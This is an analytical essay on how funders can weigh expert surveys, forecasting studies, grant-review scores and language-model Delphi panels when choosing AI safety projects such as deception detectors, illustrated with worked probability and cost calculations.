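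Averages also hide disagreement. Designing AI systems that people can formally prove safe averaged 3.92 for importance and 3.33 for tractability, but the variances were 2.63 and 2.97, so the 12 raters included strong supporters and people who thought it was nearly worthless. Raters agreed much more about monitoring agents, where both variances were 0.5 or less. A foundation considering a project on provably safe systems would learn more from calling one supporter and one skeptic than from the average.

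### When the important isn't cost-effective

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gives funders two rankings of possible priorities, one by importance and one by cost-effectiveness. Researchers from the security company Irregular, the think tank RAND and other organisations interviewed senior experts, then held a workshop where 14 participants scored the priorities. Seven more experts judged how difficult each would be to carry out. The importance ranking used the average rating, while the cost-effectiveness ranking compared importance with the effort required and with how much others were already doing.

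Only two priorities ranked in the top ten for both importance and cost-effectiveness: sharing information about threats and incidents, and a framework for managing the risks of AI agents. A national strategy for deterring attacks on AI assets ranked first for importance. An online hub of security resources ranked first for cost-effectiveness, and a standard vocabulary for the field was also in that top ten.

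Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) says that the most important priorities tend to require governments, large institutions or deep technical research, while the most cost-effective ones are basic tools the field lacks. This is probably right, but the method would favour small tasks even if it weren't, because a short rating scale limits how much more important a deterrence strategy can look than a glossary. If the glossary gets 3 for importance and 1 for effort while the strategy gets 5 for both, the glossary's ratio of importance to effort is three times the strategy's, whatever the two are really worth.

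"Cost" here includes organisational effort, coordination and difficulty as well as money. A project that needs six companies to agree on a standard would count as high-cost even if it needed only $200,000. A foundation with plenty of money and few contacts in government might want nearly the opposite ranking from a ministry. The foundation should ask experts for both a budget and a list of the people who would have to cooperate.

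Specifications for rigorous security red-teaming of AI systems came second for cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues disclose that Irregular sells red-teaming and could profit if others adopt the recommendations. The experts in the workshop and the difficulty assessment determined the rankings, but Irregular's staff helped design the interviews and the workshop. RAND gave the disclosure to independent reviewers and asked whether the method could favour companies with a stake. This precaution makes the ranking more credible than one from a company working alone, but a funder should still get a second opinion on the red-teaming item.

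The two prioritisation exercises gave similar results for confidential computing. O'Brien and colleagues found it important and somewhat hard to advance, and the 2026 workshop ranked it fourth for importance but outside the top ten for cost-effectiveness. The agreement is modest support for these findings, because O'Brien's respondents were anonymous, so nobody can check how many people took part in both exercises.

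### Estimating how far a risk would fall

In its biorisk survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts to estimate the chance of a large epidemic in 2028 with and without specific safeguards. The other surveys lack comparable estimates.

The Forecasting Research Institute's abstract presents figures from different scenarios as one sequence, a rise from 0.3% to 1.5% and then a fall to 0.4%. The 1.5% assumes that AI matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. The 0.4% comes from the question about safeguards, which used a baseline of 1.25%, the estimate for a world where AI helps half of non-experts make influenza virus. The fall is therefore 0.85 percentage points, and subtracting 0.4% from 1.5% would overstate it by almost a third.

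With an estimate like this, a foundation can at least start a calculation. Cutting the annual chance of an epidemic by 0.85 points prevents 850 expected deaths, if the epidemic is just large enough to count. Suppose the foundation thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will be that helpful to novices by 2028, and that a $2 million campaign would raise the chance of getting all the safeguards by one percentage point. The campaign would then prevent:

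850 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.85 expected deaths in 2028

For an epidemic that killed ten million people, the figure would be 85. The 10% and the one point are guesses, but the foundation can see which guesses matter and ask someone about them, which it can't do with a result like "87% of experts agree".

The 0.85-point difference is for a whole package of safeguards. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the package included jailbreak protection, screening of genetic orders, and keeping the weights of the most capable models private. A funder of jailbreak research would be paying for only one part of it. The difference is also approximate because it comes from subtracting one median from another, and the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the next.

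Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study compared futures with and without safeguards for 24 risks, but with a much vaguer idea of what the safeguards were. Under "business as usual", nobody adds any AI-specific measures. Under "pragmatic mitigations", organisations and governments make practical, cost-effective efforts. These are some of the average probabilities of a catastrophe within five years:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
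|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing unintended goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive pressure to cut corners | 16.6% | 7% |

Experts estimated that 18 of 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. Five stayed above 10% with mitigations, and none fell below 5%.

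The drop from 17% to 9% is weak support for any one grant application, because it is the effect experts expect from everyone's sensible efforts combined. A single detector would contribute a tiny part of it. Saeri and colleagues say they didn't ask which mitigations would work or how tractable each risk is. They kept the description of the mitigations short to avoid anchoring experts on a number, and accept that experts may have imagined different policies. For example, one might have pictured a few voluntary audits and another a new regulator with a large budget.

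Most of the biggest drops were in risks that started high and so had further to fall. The risks from dangerous capabilities and competitive pressure both fell by about ten points, but this was a 44% reduction in the first and a 58% reduction in the second. Neither the point drop nor the percentage reduction shows which risk would cost less to reduce.

These probabilities also aren't directly comparable with those from the biorisk survey. Saeri and colleagues counted either more than a million deaths or financial losses above $100 billion as catastrophic, so cyberattacks that caused such losses would qualify even if they killed no one. They also asked about a five-year period instead of one year, and reported averages instead of medians, so a few very worried experts could have raised the figures. The difference between 0.3% and 21% therefore doesn't show that experts became 70 times more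 worried.

### Who fills in the survey

All six samples consist of people who were selected and then chose to reply. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited researchers whose papers they had cited as examples of each area, so many raters had probably helped to create the field they were rating. Because the survey was anonymous, nobody can check whether they favoured their own work. Of the 53 raters, 52 found at least one area both important and tractable, which is unsurprising because people seldom spend years on research they consider unimportant or hopeless. O'Brien and colleagues nevertheless treat this result as a strong signal for funders.

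Saeri and colleagues accepted volunteers through a public form and acknowledge that these volunteers may be unusually worried. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk, far more than in the research-priorities survey, but a larger sample doesn't correct this bias. If worried people are twice as likely to reply, they'll be over-represented whether 30 people reply or 3,000.

Letting people rate only what they know also has a drawback. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth when all 272 experts could name their top three concerns, but 20th when those with relevant expertise rated its severity. The two rankings came from different questions as well as different people, so neither is obviously right. A funder choosing between whole fields would want to consult both specialists and well-informed outsiders, and should look at their answers separately.

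### Applying a survey to one proposal

Suppose the applicants proposing the detector write that experts rank their field third of 76. They could mean the area that covers tests for deception, which did come third, based on four people's ratings. But the project could equally belong under eliciting latent knowledge, which came 39th, or analysing the features and circuits inside a model, which came 60th. Applicants will naturally choose the label with the best rank, so the foundation should work out which areas the project belongs to before reading what they claim.

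Even the right label gives a funder little information about an individual project. The survey helps the funder judge whether the problem is real and, roughly, whether other fields deserve the money more, but it doesn't help them assess the method, the team or earlier attempts.

The foundation can still use the ratings to improve the questions it asks its panel. Four experts gave tests for deception an average of 4.25 for tractability, while Smith and colleagues argued that the field lacked trustworthy examples of deception. Both could be right if the best use of the money is to create those examples. The foundation should ask its panel whether $2 million would do more good spent on a shared test set than on another detector.

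The written comments may be more useful than the scores. Several of O'Brien's respondents suggested borrowing methods from experimental psychology, such as checking that a test measures what it is supposed to measure. This supports putting a psychologist on the detector panel. Another concern was that researchers may miss hidden abilities they don't already suspect. The foundation could therefore ask about kinds of lies that the applicants haven't thought of. The appendix also cites example papers for each research area, so the foundation could use it to find people to consult.

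The age of a survey also matters. O'Brien's experts answered between December 2024 and March 2025, and the report, published that May, already noted new problems with reasoning models. A judgement that an area is important probably stays valid longer than one about what $10 million would achieve, because other funders may since have funded the work and better models may have made it easier.

A new survey only makes sense for a funder planning to spend across a whole field. The Unjournal's managers want one with a more careful sample and sharper questions, and Saeri and colleagues suggest a separate Delphi study of how effective and tractable mitigations are. It would need to put a cost and an effect into the same question, for example:

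> Suppose the law gave outside auditors three months to test each of the most capable AI models before release, at a cost of $5 million per model. By how many percentage points would this change the chance that AI contributes to more than 100,000 deaths in any single year before 2032?

Two experts who both strongly agree that companies should allow audits might answer "a tenth of a point" and "three points", but both would have given audits a 5 on a five-point scale.

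## How well experts predict which proposals will work

If one expert predicts an effect of a tenth of a point and another predicts three points, the foundation needs to know how far to trust each. Researchers can check a forecast only after someone tries the intervention and measures the result, so most of the evidence comes from economics, public health and psychology, though some concerns AI research.

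### Choosing the better of two policies

Experts seem to predict best when they compare two interventions and their answers are averaged. In *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Otis compared forecasts by 863 academics, mostly economists, with the results of seven large randomised trials. The trials covered cash transfers and psychotherapy in Kenya, job-skills training in Jordan, vaccination in Sweden and short persuasive messages in several places. Each trial had its own group of forecasters, who estimated the effect of each intervention. Otis then made 161 comparisons between pairs of interventions and checked how often the academics had expected more from the one that did better.

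In a paper by Otis, individuals picked the better of two policies 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Averaging the predictions of ten people raised this to about 83%, and averaging those of 30 raised it to 86%. The abstract reports that groups of 30 were right 92% of the time when the two policies' measured effects clearly differed.

In the Swedish trial, a payment of about $24 for getting a COVID-19 vaccine raised vaccination by just over four percentage points, while information about the vaccine's safety and efficacy raised it by 0.7. Only 55% of the 52 forecasters expected the payment to do better, but the average forecast of a group of ten favoured it 95% of the time. Presumably those who preferred the payment expected a large gap and those who preferred the information expected a small one. A vote would not have recorded the size of those gaps, which is a reason to ask experts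 for numbers.

Otis simulated the panels of ten. A computer drew ten names at random from the 52, sometimes picking the same person twice, and averaged their forecasts for each option. It counted the group as right if the better option had the higher average, then repeated the draw thousands of times for every group size up to 30. This method doesn't guarantee that bigger groups will look better. As groups grow, their average moves towards the average of all 52 people, and if that average favours the wrong policy, bigger groups are wrong more often.

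Averaging experts' estimates reduces their individual errors but not the errors they share, so a group can be less likely to be right than a single expert. Suppose 60% of experts prefer the worse of two detectors, and their estimates follow a normal distribution. A single expert then picks the better detector 40% of the time, while the average of ten experts' estimates picks it 21% of the time and the average of 30 only 8%.

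Otis's results hint at such shared mistakes. The academics were individually right 65% of the time. If they had leaned the right way by the same amount in every comparison, groups of 30 would have been right about 98% of the time. The groups were right only 86% of the time, so in some comparisons the academics as a whole probably leaned the wrong way or didn't lean at all.

Expert advice is still worth paying for. Suppose the foundation has to choose between two detector projects that cost the same, and the better one is worth $1 million more. With experts as accurate as Otis's, consulting one would beat a coin toss by $150,000 on average, consulting ten by $330,000 and consulting 30 by $360,000. At $1,000 for each half-day review, the first ten experts cost $10,000 and add $330,000, while the next 20 cost $20,000 and add about $30,000.

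The 161 comparisons are weaker evidence than 161 independent ones would be, because they overlap. A trial of eight interventions produces 28 pairs, and an expert who badly misjudges one intervention can get all seven of its pairs wrong. Otis did not adjust for this. Accuracy also varied between trials. Individual experts did well on psychotherapy versus cash in Kenya but were close to chance on messages about wearing masks in the United States. Averaging the experts' predictions improved accuracy in all seven trials.

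### Which experts were more accurate

A foundation may struggle to replace the ten experts with one well-chosen person. DellaVigna and Pope (2017) looked for ways to identify such a person in *Predicting Experimental Results* and mostly failed. Nearly 10,000 online workers alternately pressed the "a" and "b" keys for ten minutes, under 18 incentives such as payment per 100 points, a donation to charity or a comparison with other workers. The researchers showed 208 academics the results for three levels of pay and asked them to forecast the results for the other 15 incentives.

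The average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and was more accurate than 96% of the academics whose answers went into it. In the 2016 version of the paper, DellaVigna and Pope report that the typical individual forecast was off by 8% of the average score, while the average forecast was off by 5%. Averaging just five forecasts gave a large improvement.

Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors. Academics with more citations were no more accurate than others, nor were those who had published on the topic or run experiments on the same online platform. The academics had expected their most cited colleagues to do better.

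Accuracy on one forecast was a better guide to accuracy on the rest, especially among students. Using such signs, DellaVigna and Pope could select a group, made up of a fifth of the undergraduates and PhD students, that was 15% more accurate than the academics. The same method helped much less in selecting academics. This gives the foundation a modest reason to include one or two test questions with known answers, and a stronger reason not to worry about whether its panelists are famous enough.

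The academics predicted participants' scores more accurately than undergraduates, business students and online workers did, but these laypeople ranked the incentives just as well. The online workers' average forecast had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the results, compared with 0.83 for the academics. If this carried over to AI safety, a funder who only wanted to rank proposals could use cheaper judges. But anyone can imagine doing the experiment's task, which was pressing keys, and few online workers could judge which deception detectors work best.

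Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, compared the economists' forecasts with a simple rule that drew straight lines between the three results they had seen, as if workers cared only about pay. The economists were no more accurate than the rule. However, Bowen appears to have scored each economist separately. The average of their forecasts was off by about 100 points on scores of around 2,000, while the more accurate version of the rule was typically off by about 186. The two figures measure error slightly differently, but the average forecast would probably have been more accurate than the rule.

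### Large trials that surprised the experts

Groups did much worse when they had to say how big an effect would be. Bowen reanalysed forecasts for three collections of behavioural trials, in which researchers tried to change what people do with messages, reminders and small rewards:

| Trials | Average forecast | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Programmes to get gym members to exercise | 2.5 extra visits a week | One extra visit every six weeks |
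| Text messages about flu vaccination | 4.5 more people vaccinated per 100 | 2.1 more |
| 126 trials by two American "nudge units" | 5.0 percentage points | 1.6 percentage points |

In all three, always predicting no effect would have been more accurate than the behavioural scientists' predictions. Averaging those predictions would not have changed this. In the nudge-unit trials, the scientists overestimated the effect by 3.37 points on average. Even if averaging had removed all the differences between forecasters, their squared error would have been at least 11.4 (3.37²), compared with 7.5 for always predicting zero.

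The flu figure is the least certain of the three. It comes from only 24 forecasters, and Bowen's 95% interval for their overestimate runs from 0.3 to 5.9 people per 100. Collins (2022), however, says in *Megastudy scepticism* that the scientists in that trial underestimated the effect by about a quarter, so a few very high guesses may have raised Bowen's average.

Predicting that nothing works is also useless to a funder who has to choose something, because it gives every proposal the same score. Such a prediction can be accurate about small effects without helping anyone find the largest. The best evidence on whether experts could rank these interventions comes from megastudies. *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) defines these as huge field experiments that test many treatments at once, in one sample, with the same objectively measured outcome.

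The gym trial was a megastudy that tested more than 50 programmes on 61,293 members. Milkman, Gromet and colleagues report in *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* that impartial judges failed to predict which programmes would work best. The most effective programme offered tiny rewards for coming back after a missed workout.

Collins thinks it's too early to conclude from this that experts can't rank gym programmes. Each forecaster saw only three programmes, and each programme got five to 17 forecasts from each type of forecaster. The programmes' results were also close together, with only 13 of 53 differing reliably from any other, so even a perfect forecaster would have had trouble showing their skill.

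Milkman, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not*, tested eight text message reminders to get a COVID-19 booster on 3.66 million pharmacy customers. One message also offered a free return ride to the pharmacy. The median forecast among 163 behavioural scientists was that this message would raise vaccination by 6.6 percentage points, more than any other. It raised vaccination by 0.97 points, about the same as a plain reminder. Across the eight messages, the correlation between the scientists' forecasts and the results was 0.24.

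That figure is low partly because the best and worst messages differed by only 0.26 points, which made them hard to rank. But the scientists had expected the rides to do much better than the other options. Rides cost money, and the American government had backed a similar scheme in 2021 that was never evaluated.

Milkman and colleagues suspect that the scientists overlooked the base rate. Only about 5% of customers who got no message had the booster within a month. The increases the scientists expected were similar to those in earlier trials, where many more people were getting vaccinated anyway. An AI researcher could make the same mistake by recalling that a safeguard prevented ten failures per hundred attempts and expecting the same reduction on a model that fails only twice per hundred. Asking first for the failure rate without the safeguard would catch this.

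Experts can also trust finished research too much. Bowen reports that 76 psychologists gave published findings in their field a 54% chance of holding up when other researchers repeated the experiments. About 32% did, and giving every study a 50% chance would have been more accurate. A foundation's experts who are impressed by the detector's 95% may likewise be too confident that the result would hold up.

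Experts' forecasts are sometimes informative. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 people forecast the effects of seven messages about masks. Academics and practitioners were more accurate than laypeople, and the forecasts were correlated with the results, though every group overestimated the effects. In the flu trial, however, Collins notes that laypeople's forecasts had a correlation of 0.6 with the results, while forecasts by the scientists who designed the messages had no correlation with them. Perhaps the designers were too attached to their own ideas to compare them fairly.

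### Judging research from a plan

The foundation's experts have to predict how research will turn out, which is harder to score than vaccinations. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) found a way to check such predictions. They started with ideas for new ways of prompting language models, some from human researchers and some from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reviewers had already scored these ideas from written plans. Si and his colleagues then randomly assigned the ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent an average of 103 hours carrying one out and writing a short paper. A new set of 58 reviewers scored the papers without knowing the source of each idea.

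These are the average scores out of ten:

| | Human ideas, plan | Human ideas, finished | AI ideas, plan | AI ideas, finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The reviewers clearly overrated the AI's ideas. Their scores for human ideas look much more accurate on average, but they gave almost no indication of which of those ideas would succeed. The correlation between expected and actual effectiveness was 0.02 across the 19 human ideas and 0.17 across the 24 AI ideas. For excitement, the correlation across the AI ideas was −0.32, meaning that the ideas reviewers found more exciting at first tended to excite them less in the end.

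With so few projects, the correlations are uncertain, and the 0.17 is compatible with anything from about −0.25 to 0.54. Different people did the second round of scoring, and reviewers disagree with each other even about finished papers, which would weaken any correlation. The ideas were also all meant to be feasible within three months, so the study didn't test whether reviewers could reject hopeless ones. Still, experts have also done badly in another test of predicting AI research, where a vote of five experts on which of two research ideas would do better was right only 48.9% of the time.

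The written reviews help explain what went wrong. Reviewers of the plans often assumed that the method would work and scored how good the paper would be if it did. One wrote that the outcome was hard to predict but that the paper would deserve acceptance anywhere if the experiments succeeded, without estimating how likely that was.

Reviewers of the finished papers could see the results, and they found problems that the earlier reviewers had hardly mentioned. One method barely improved on asking the model to be empathetic. Other projects tested their methods only against the weakest alternatives, used unusual measures of success or needed a lot of computing power. One AI-written plan relied on a dataset that didn't exist.

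Six of the AI plans also called for people to assess the results, for example by recruiting native speakers of several languages, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. For one of these ideas, the proposed study with native speakers had been a major reason for its high excitement scores. Leaving out all six ideas didn't change the main results, though, so the switch to automatic scoring accounts for only a small part of the drop.

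A careful reader of the plan could have caught several of these problems. The foundation can ask each expert to name the simplest rival method and check that the applicants will test against it. For the detector, the simplest rival is asking the model follow-up questions. The foundation can also ask whether the data exist, who will label them and what the labeling will cost. These questions matter more now that applicants can write a polished proposal with a language model. Today's models are much more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so their plans may be more realistic, or just more persuasive.

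### Whether review scores predict results

A funder can check whether its grant reviewers' scores predict results by comparing the two among the projects it funded. This check is biased against the reviewers, because the funder never sees how the proposals they rejected would have turned out.

Suppose a funder like AISI gets 800 applications and funds the 60 with the highest scores. Suppose also that the correlation between score and eventual success would be 0.5 across all 800, which is very good. Among the 60 winners it would be only about 0.22, because their scores are all high and differ little (this assumes normal distributions). With 60 projects, chance could plausibly produce a correlation of 0.22. The funder might conclude that its reviewers were useless, when they had screened out hundreds of worse projects.

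Other biases make reviewers look better at predicting success than they are. If the highest-scoring projects get the largest grants, they may do well because of the money. If the funder measures success by citations, it partly measures whether researchers like the work, which is what the reviewers were already judging.

A funder can better test whether experts' scores predict results by choosing at random among proposals near the cutoff, then comparing how the higher- and lower-scoring ones turn out. It can also check how rejected applicants did if they got money elsewhere. Asking experts to forecast whether projects will reach specific milestones by set dates would also help, though the funder might wait years for the results.

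A panel that averages its scores may pass over a novel proposal that two reviewers love and two think is nonsense. Reviewers can also overrate novelty. In Si and colleagues' study, they rated the AI's plans as more novel than the human ones, 5.8 against 4.9, but the difference disappeared once they could read the papers. Novelty scores from before and after the papers were available had a correlation close to zero, for both AI and human ideas. Reviewers may call a plan new only because they haven't seen its vocabulary before. The foundation should ask them to name the closest existing work and say exactly what the applicants would do differently.

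### When forecasts are more reliable

Forecasters were better at comparing options than at estimating effect sizes, provided the options differed enough. Otis's groups were more accurate on pairs with clearly different effects, while the booster messages had such similar effects that ranking them hardly mattered. If two detectors would perform almost equally well, the foundation can choose the cheaper one without paying for more opinions.

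Experts probably also forecast better when they have comparable results to refer to. DellaVigna and Pope showed their academics three real results from the same task, and the academics' forecasts were roughly the right size. The booster forecasters knew only how many people got vaccinated without a message, and the scientists' estimates were two to seven times too high. This isn't a clean test because the tasks differed in other ways, but funders can easily show experts how three earlier detectors did on unfamiliar lies.

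Past results predict new ones imperfectly. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, calculated how well earlier trials of a development programme would predict the next trial of the same programme. The median error was 0.09 standard deviations and the average was 0.17, so most predictions were fairly close and a few were far off. Vivalt also found that language models forecast more accurately when the study's plan was longer. Human reviewers may also forecast better when they have more detail.

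Experience seeing results may help experts more than prestige does. In the nudge-unit trials, Bowen estimates that people who had never run such a trial overestimated effects by about 3.6 percentage points, while the most experienced group, who had run more than five, still overestimated them by 2.2 points. The difference could be due to chance.

### From text messages to AI safety

A funder can't reliably correct for this optimism by dividing every expert's estimate by the same number, because the size of the error varied widely between trials. The average forecast was about twice the actual effect for flu messages, three times for the nudge units and 15 times for gym programmes. In AI, experts have also made large errors in the other direction, by underestimating how fast models would improve. An expert could easily overestimate how well a detector will work and underestimate how capable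 the models it monitors will be, and both mistakes would make the project look better than it is.

The benefit of averaging should carry over, because it comes from arithmetic, not the subject. Its size depends on how independent the experts are. Otis's forecasters answered separately, and the foundation's could too. But researchers who build detectors have mostly read the same papers and run the same tests, so they may share an error that adding ten more of them would only reinforce. The psychologist and the engineer on the foundation's panel are more likely to be wrong in different ways.

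Si and colleagues' study is the closest to the foundation's decision. The reviewers were AI researchers, and six of the 43 projects were about safety, including defences against harmful prompts. However, all the ideas were about prompting, and the reviewers scored plans instead of comparing them or giving probabilities. The results suggest that the foundation shouldn't choose between two plausible proposals based on small differences in score, though they don't show that a better procedure would fail.

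The behavioural evidence is most relevant to predicting whether the detector will catch new kinds of lie, which a pilot could settle anyway. Nobody knows whether experts would be as accurate as Otis's economists or as inaccurate as the gym forecasters at predicting whether it would catch a capable model hiding its intentions.

One advantage of AI safety over public health is that a laboratory can run ten detectors on the same transcripts in days, whereas testing another text message takes thousands more people. Duckworth and Milkman say that megastudies build partly on a practice from machine learning, in which researchers compete on the same data with the same measure of success. A group of funders could do this for detectors by paying an outside lab to collect a hidden set of lies, asking experts to predict how the detectors will rank, and then running the test. They would learn which detectors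 work and which experts to consult next time. The lab would first have to find lies that everyone agrees are lies, a problem that Smith and colleagues raised.

Policy proposals are harder to test this way. Duckworth and Milkman point out that researchers can more easily randomly assign people to different messages than to different laws, and that some of the most effective policies may be impossible to test in a megastudy. A funder choosing between a campaign for compulsory audits and one for incident reporting can still ask ten people which would do more good and average their answers, but it can't assume that they'll be right 83% of the time.

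## Using models to approximate expert judgement

Averaging ten experts' answers works better than relying on one, but a funder with 800 applications can't call ten people about each. It could instead build a model of an expert's judgement and use it on every application. The model might be three weights in a spreadsheet, or a language model that reads the whole proposal.

### A formula fitted to an expert's ratings

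In 1970, Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinical psychologists who had judged from personality tests whether patients were neurotic or psychotic. For each psychologist, he fitted a formula that predicted that person's judgements from the patients' test scores. The psychologists' judgements had an average correlation of 0.28 with the real diagnoses, while the formulas' predictions averaged 0.31. Robyn Dawes later reported that giving every test score equal weight produced a correlation of 0.34.

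The formulas outperformed the people they copied because the formulas were consistent. A psychologist who is tired, or who has just seen three psychotic patients, may judge the same test results differently from the day before. The formula applies the psychologist's usual priorities without the daily variation.

To build one for grants, the foundation needs an expert who has scored a few dozen past proposals on, say, method, testing and team, and has also given each an overall rating. A spreadsheet's regression function finds the weights that best reproduce the overall ratings. Suppose they are 0.5 for method, 0.3 for testing and 0.2 for team. A detector project that scores 4, 2 and 5 then gets:

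0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.6

Now suppose the formula's ratings have a correlation of 0.4 with projects' later success and 0.7 with the expert's own ratings. If the expert departs from the formula only at random, the expert's correlation with success is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, and the formula wins. But the departures may contain real knowledge. If they have a correlation of *c* with success, the expert's correlation is:

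0.7 × 0.4 + √(1 − 0.7²) × *c*

This exceeds 0.4 when *c* is above about 0.17, so the expert can outperform the model even if the departures from it reflect only a little real knowledge. For example, the expert may know something the spreadsheet doesn't record, such as that the last team to try this couldn't get anyone to label its transcripts.

A formula also reproduces an expert's consistent prejudices, such as marking down proposals from unknown universities. Someone still has to score each proposal on the criteria. With only 15 rated proposals, the fitted weights would mostly reflect chance, and Dawes's result suggests weighting the criteria equally instead.

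Formulas also travel badly. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, tested two of them on experiments in training and running AI models. Nearest neighbours averages the results of the most similar past experiments, and ridge regression is a weighted sum like the one above. Claude Opus 5 predicted the same results, with and without records of past experiments. These are the average rank correlations between predicted and actual gains (the two columns mostly cover different projects):

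| | Records from the same project | Records from other projects |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Ridge regression | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Opus 5 without the records | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Opus 5 with the records | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Both formulas beat an Opus 5 that hadn't seen any records when they used records from the same project, but they did much worse than Opus 5 when they used records from other projects. In one case, nearest neighbours predicted that a variant of a training method called Muon would help, because similar changes had mostly helped in other projects. But this project already used Muon, and the variant made the results worse, as Opus 5 had predicted even without records.

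On one project, having the records mattered more than having the best model. The weakest of 13 language models with records ranked experiments slightly better than the strongest without them. A foundation that asks a language model about the detector should therefore supply the results of every earlier detector it can find.

### A Delphi panel of language models

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, had language models play every part in a Delphi study, including the organiser's. For cybersecurity questions, the procedure is:

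1. An analyst writes the question and a briefing with the relevant evidence. No human takes part after this.
2. The program starts five copies of one model and gives each a role: a defender of company networks, an analyst of malicious software, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer.
3. Each copy separately gives an estimate, a plausible range and its reasons.
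4. Another copy acts as mediator. It summarises the spread of estimates and the main arguments, without naming roles or recommending a number.
5. The five copies read the summary and revise or confirm their estimates.
6. The program combines the final estimates, using the mean for most figures and the median for quantities where a few guesses may be very high.

Lorenz and Fritz repeated SaferAI's ransomware study with models in place of human experts. Each run took about 11 minutes and cost $11 with GPT-5.1 or $76 with Claude Opus 4.1. The process takes weeks or months with human experts.

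Measuring the panel's accuracy required questions with known answers, so the panel was asked to estimate one AI agent's hidden score on three benchmarks of hacking ability, given the other agents' scores and descriptions. With GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimated and actual scores was 0.91 to 0.98, and the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other agents would have been off by 12 to 20 points.

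Those correlations are no evidence for the Delphi part of the method, because the panels in these tests answered only once, with no mediator. Some questions were also easy. On one benchmark, agents fixed security holes far more often than they found them, so simply guessing the average for each type of task gives a correlation of 0.79. Within each type of task, the panels' correlation was 0.71.

When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the benchmarks and agents, the correlation within task types fell to 0.30 on that benchmark and to −0.22 and −0.40 on the other two. People would have struggled too, since all that remained was a list of numbers with one missing. The correlations could go below zero because removing a high score lowers the average of the rest, so guesses near that average are lower when the missing score is higher. Giving the panel the agents' names restored most of the accuracy.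 The models had learned from other sources, for example, that some of the AI systems were stronger than others. A new detector from four little-known researchers has no such reputation, so the foundation shouldn't expect correlations above 0.9.

The panelists' plausible ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz hadn't asked the models for a particular level of confidence, so the models didn't fail to meet one, but a foundation that treated the ranges as 90% ranges would be far too confident. On one benchmark, the largest error came when the hidden agent was better than all the others, which is a bad sign for questions about the models of 2029.

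### SaferAI's comparison with human experts

SaferAI had already tried a simpler version in 2025. Murray and colleagues gave five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 different roles and asked them about the same ransomware scenario as the nine human experts. The models' probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower than the experts', by up to 70%.

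The models also disagreed less than the experts did, perhaps only because all five were instances of the same model. Their estimates of how much the AI would help attackers sometimes fell as the task got harder, which is contradictory because a harder task meant a more capable AI. A foundation can check its own panel for this kind of contradiction without knowing the right answers.

When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the study with other models, they found the reason for one of the gaps. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay lose $550,000 on average. The question asked for the average ransom. The human experts started from $550,000, while four of the five copies in each panel started from 30% of that, or $165,000. Both readings are defensible. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every copy started near $550,000. This difference in reading would produce a 70%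 gap, the same size as SaferAI's, though that may be a coincidence.

The mediator made the problem worse. One copy of Opus 4.1 had interpreted the question as the experts did and answered $575,000, but it cut its answer to $275,000 after the mediator's summary described one estimate as notably higher than the rest. The foundation should therefore keep the first-round answers and read the reasons for the outliers before any copy revises its answer.

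The reasons given for estimates don't always explain why the estimates differ, however. For the most capable AI in the study, the median estimate of the number of attackers was 30 from the human experts, 27 from GPT-5.1 and 175 from Opus 4.1. Opus 4.1's estimate was more than six times GPT-5.1's, even though both models listed the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a saturated market.

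### Predicting which research idea will work

Judging a new idea is harder than forecasting a benchmark score from a list of similar scores. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of ideas, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model, that conference papers had compared on at least three benchmarks. The task was to read both descriptions, without the results, and say which idea had won on more benchmarks.

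Their system combined a search tool for older papers with a version of GPT-4.1 that they had fine-tuned on 6,000 past pairs and their winners. It picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 test pairs, each with at least one idea newer than GPT-4.1's original training data.

To compare the system with humans, Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in language processing and had five of them vote on each of 45 difficult pairs. The votes were right on 22 pairs (48.9%), while the system was right on 29 (64.4%). Even choosing the best researcher for each topic after seeing the answers gave only 27 correct pairs. The researchers spent about nine minutes on each pair, so an expert with half a day might do better. With only 45 pairs, the system's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 78%.

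Untuned models of that time, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than chance. But Wen and colleagues scored them strictly, showing each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and counting the answer as wrong if the model's choice changed. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%, so part of the failure was inconsistency rather than bad judgement.

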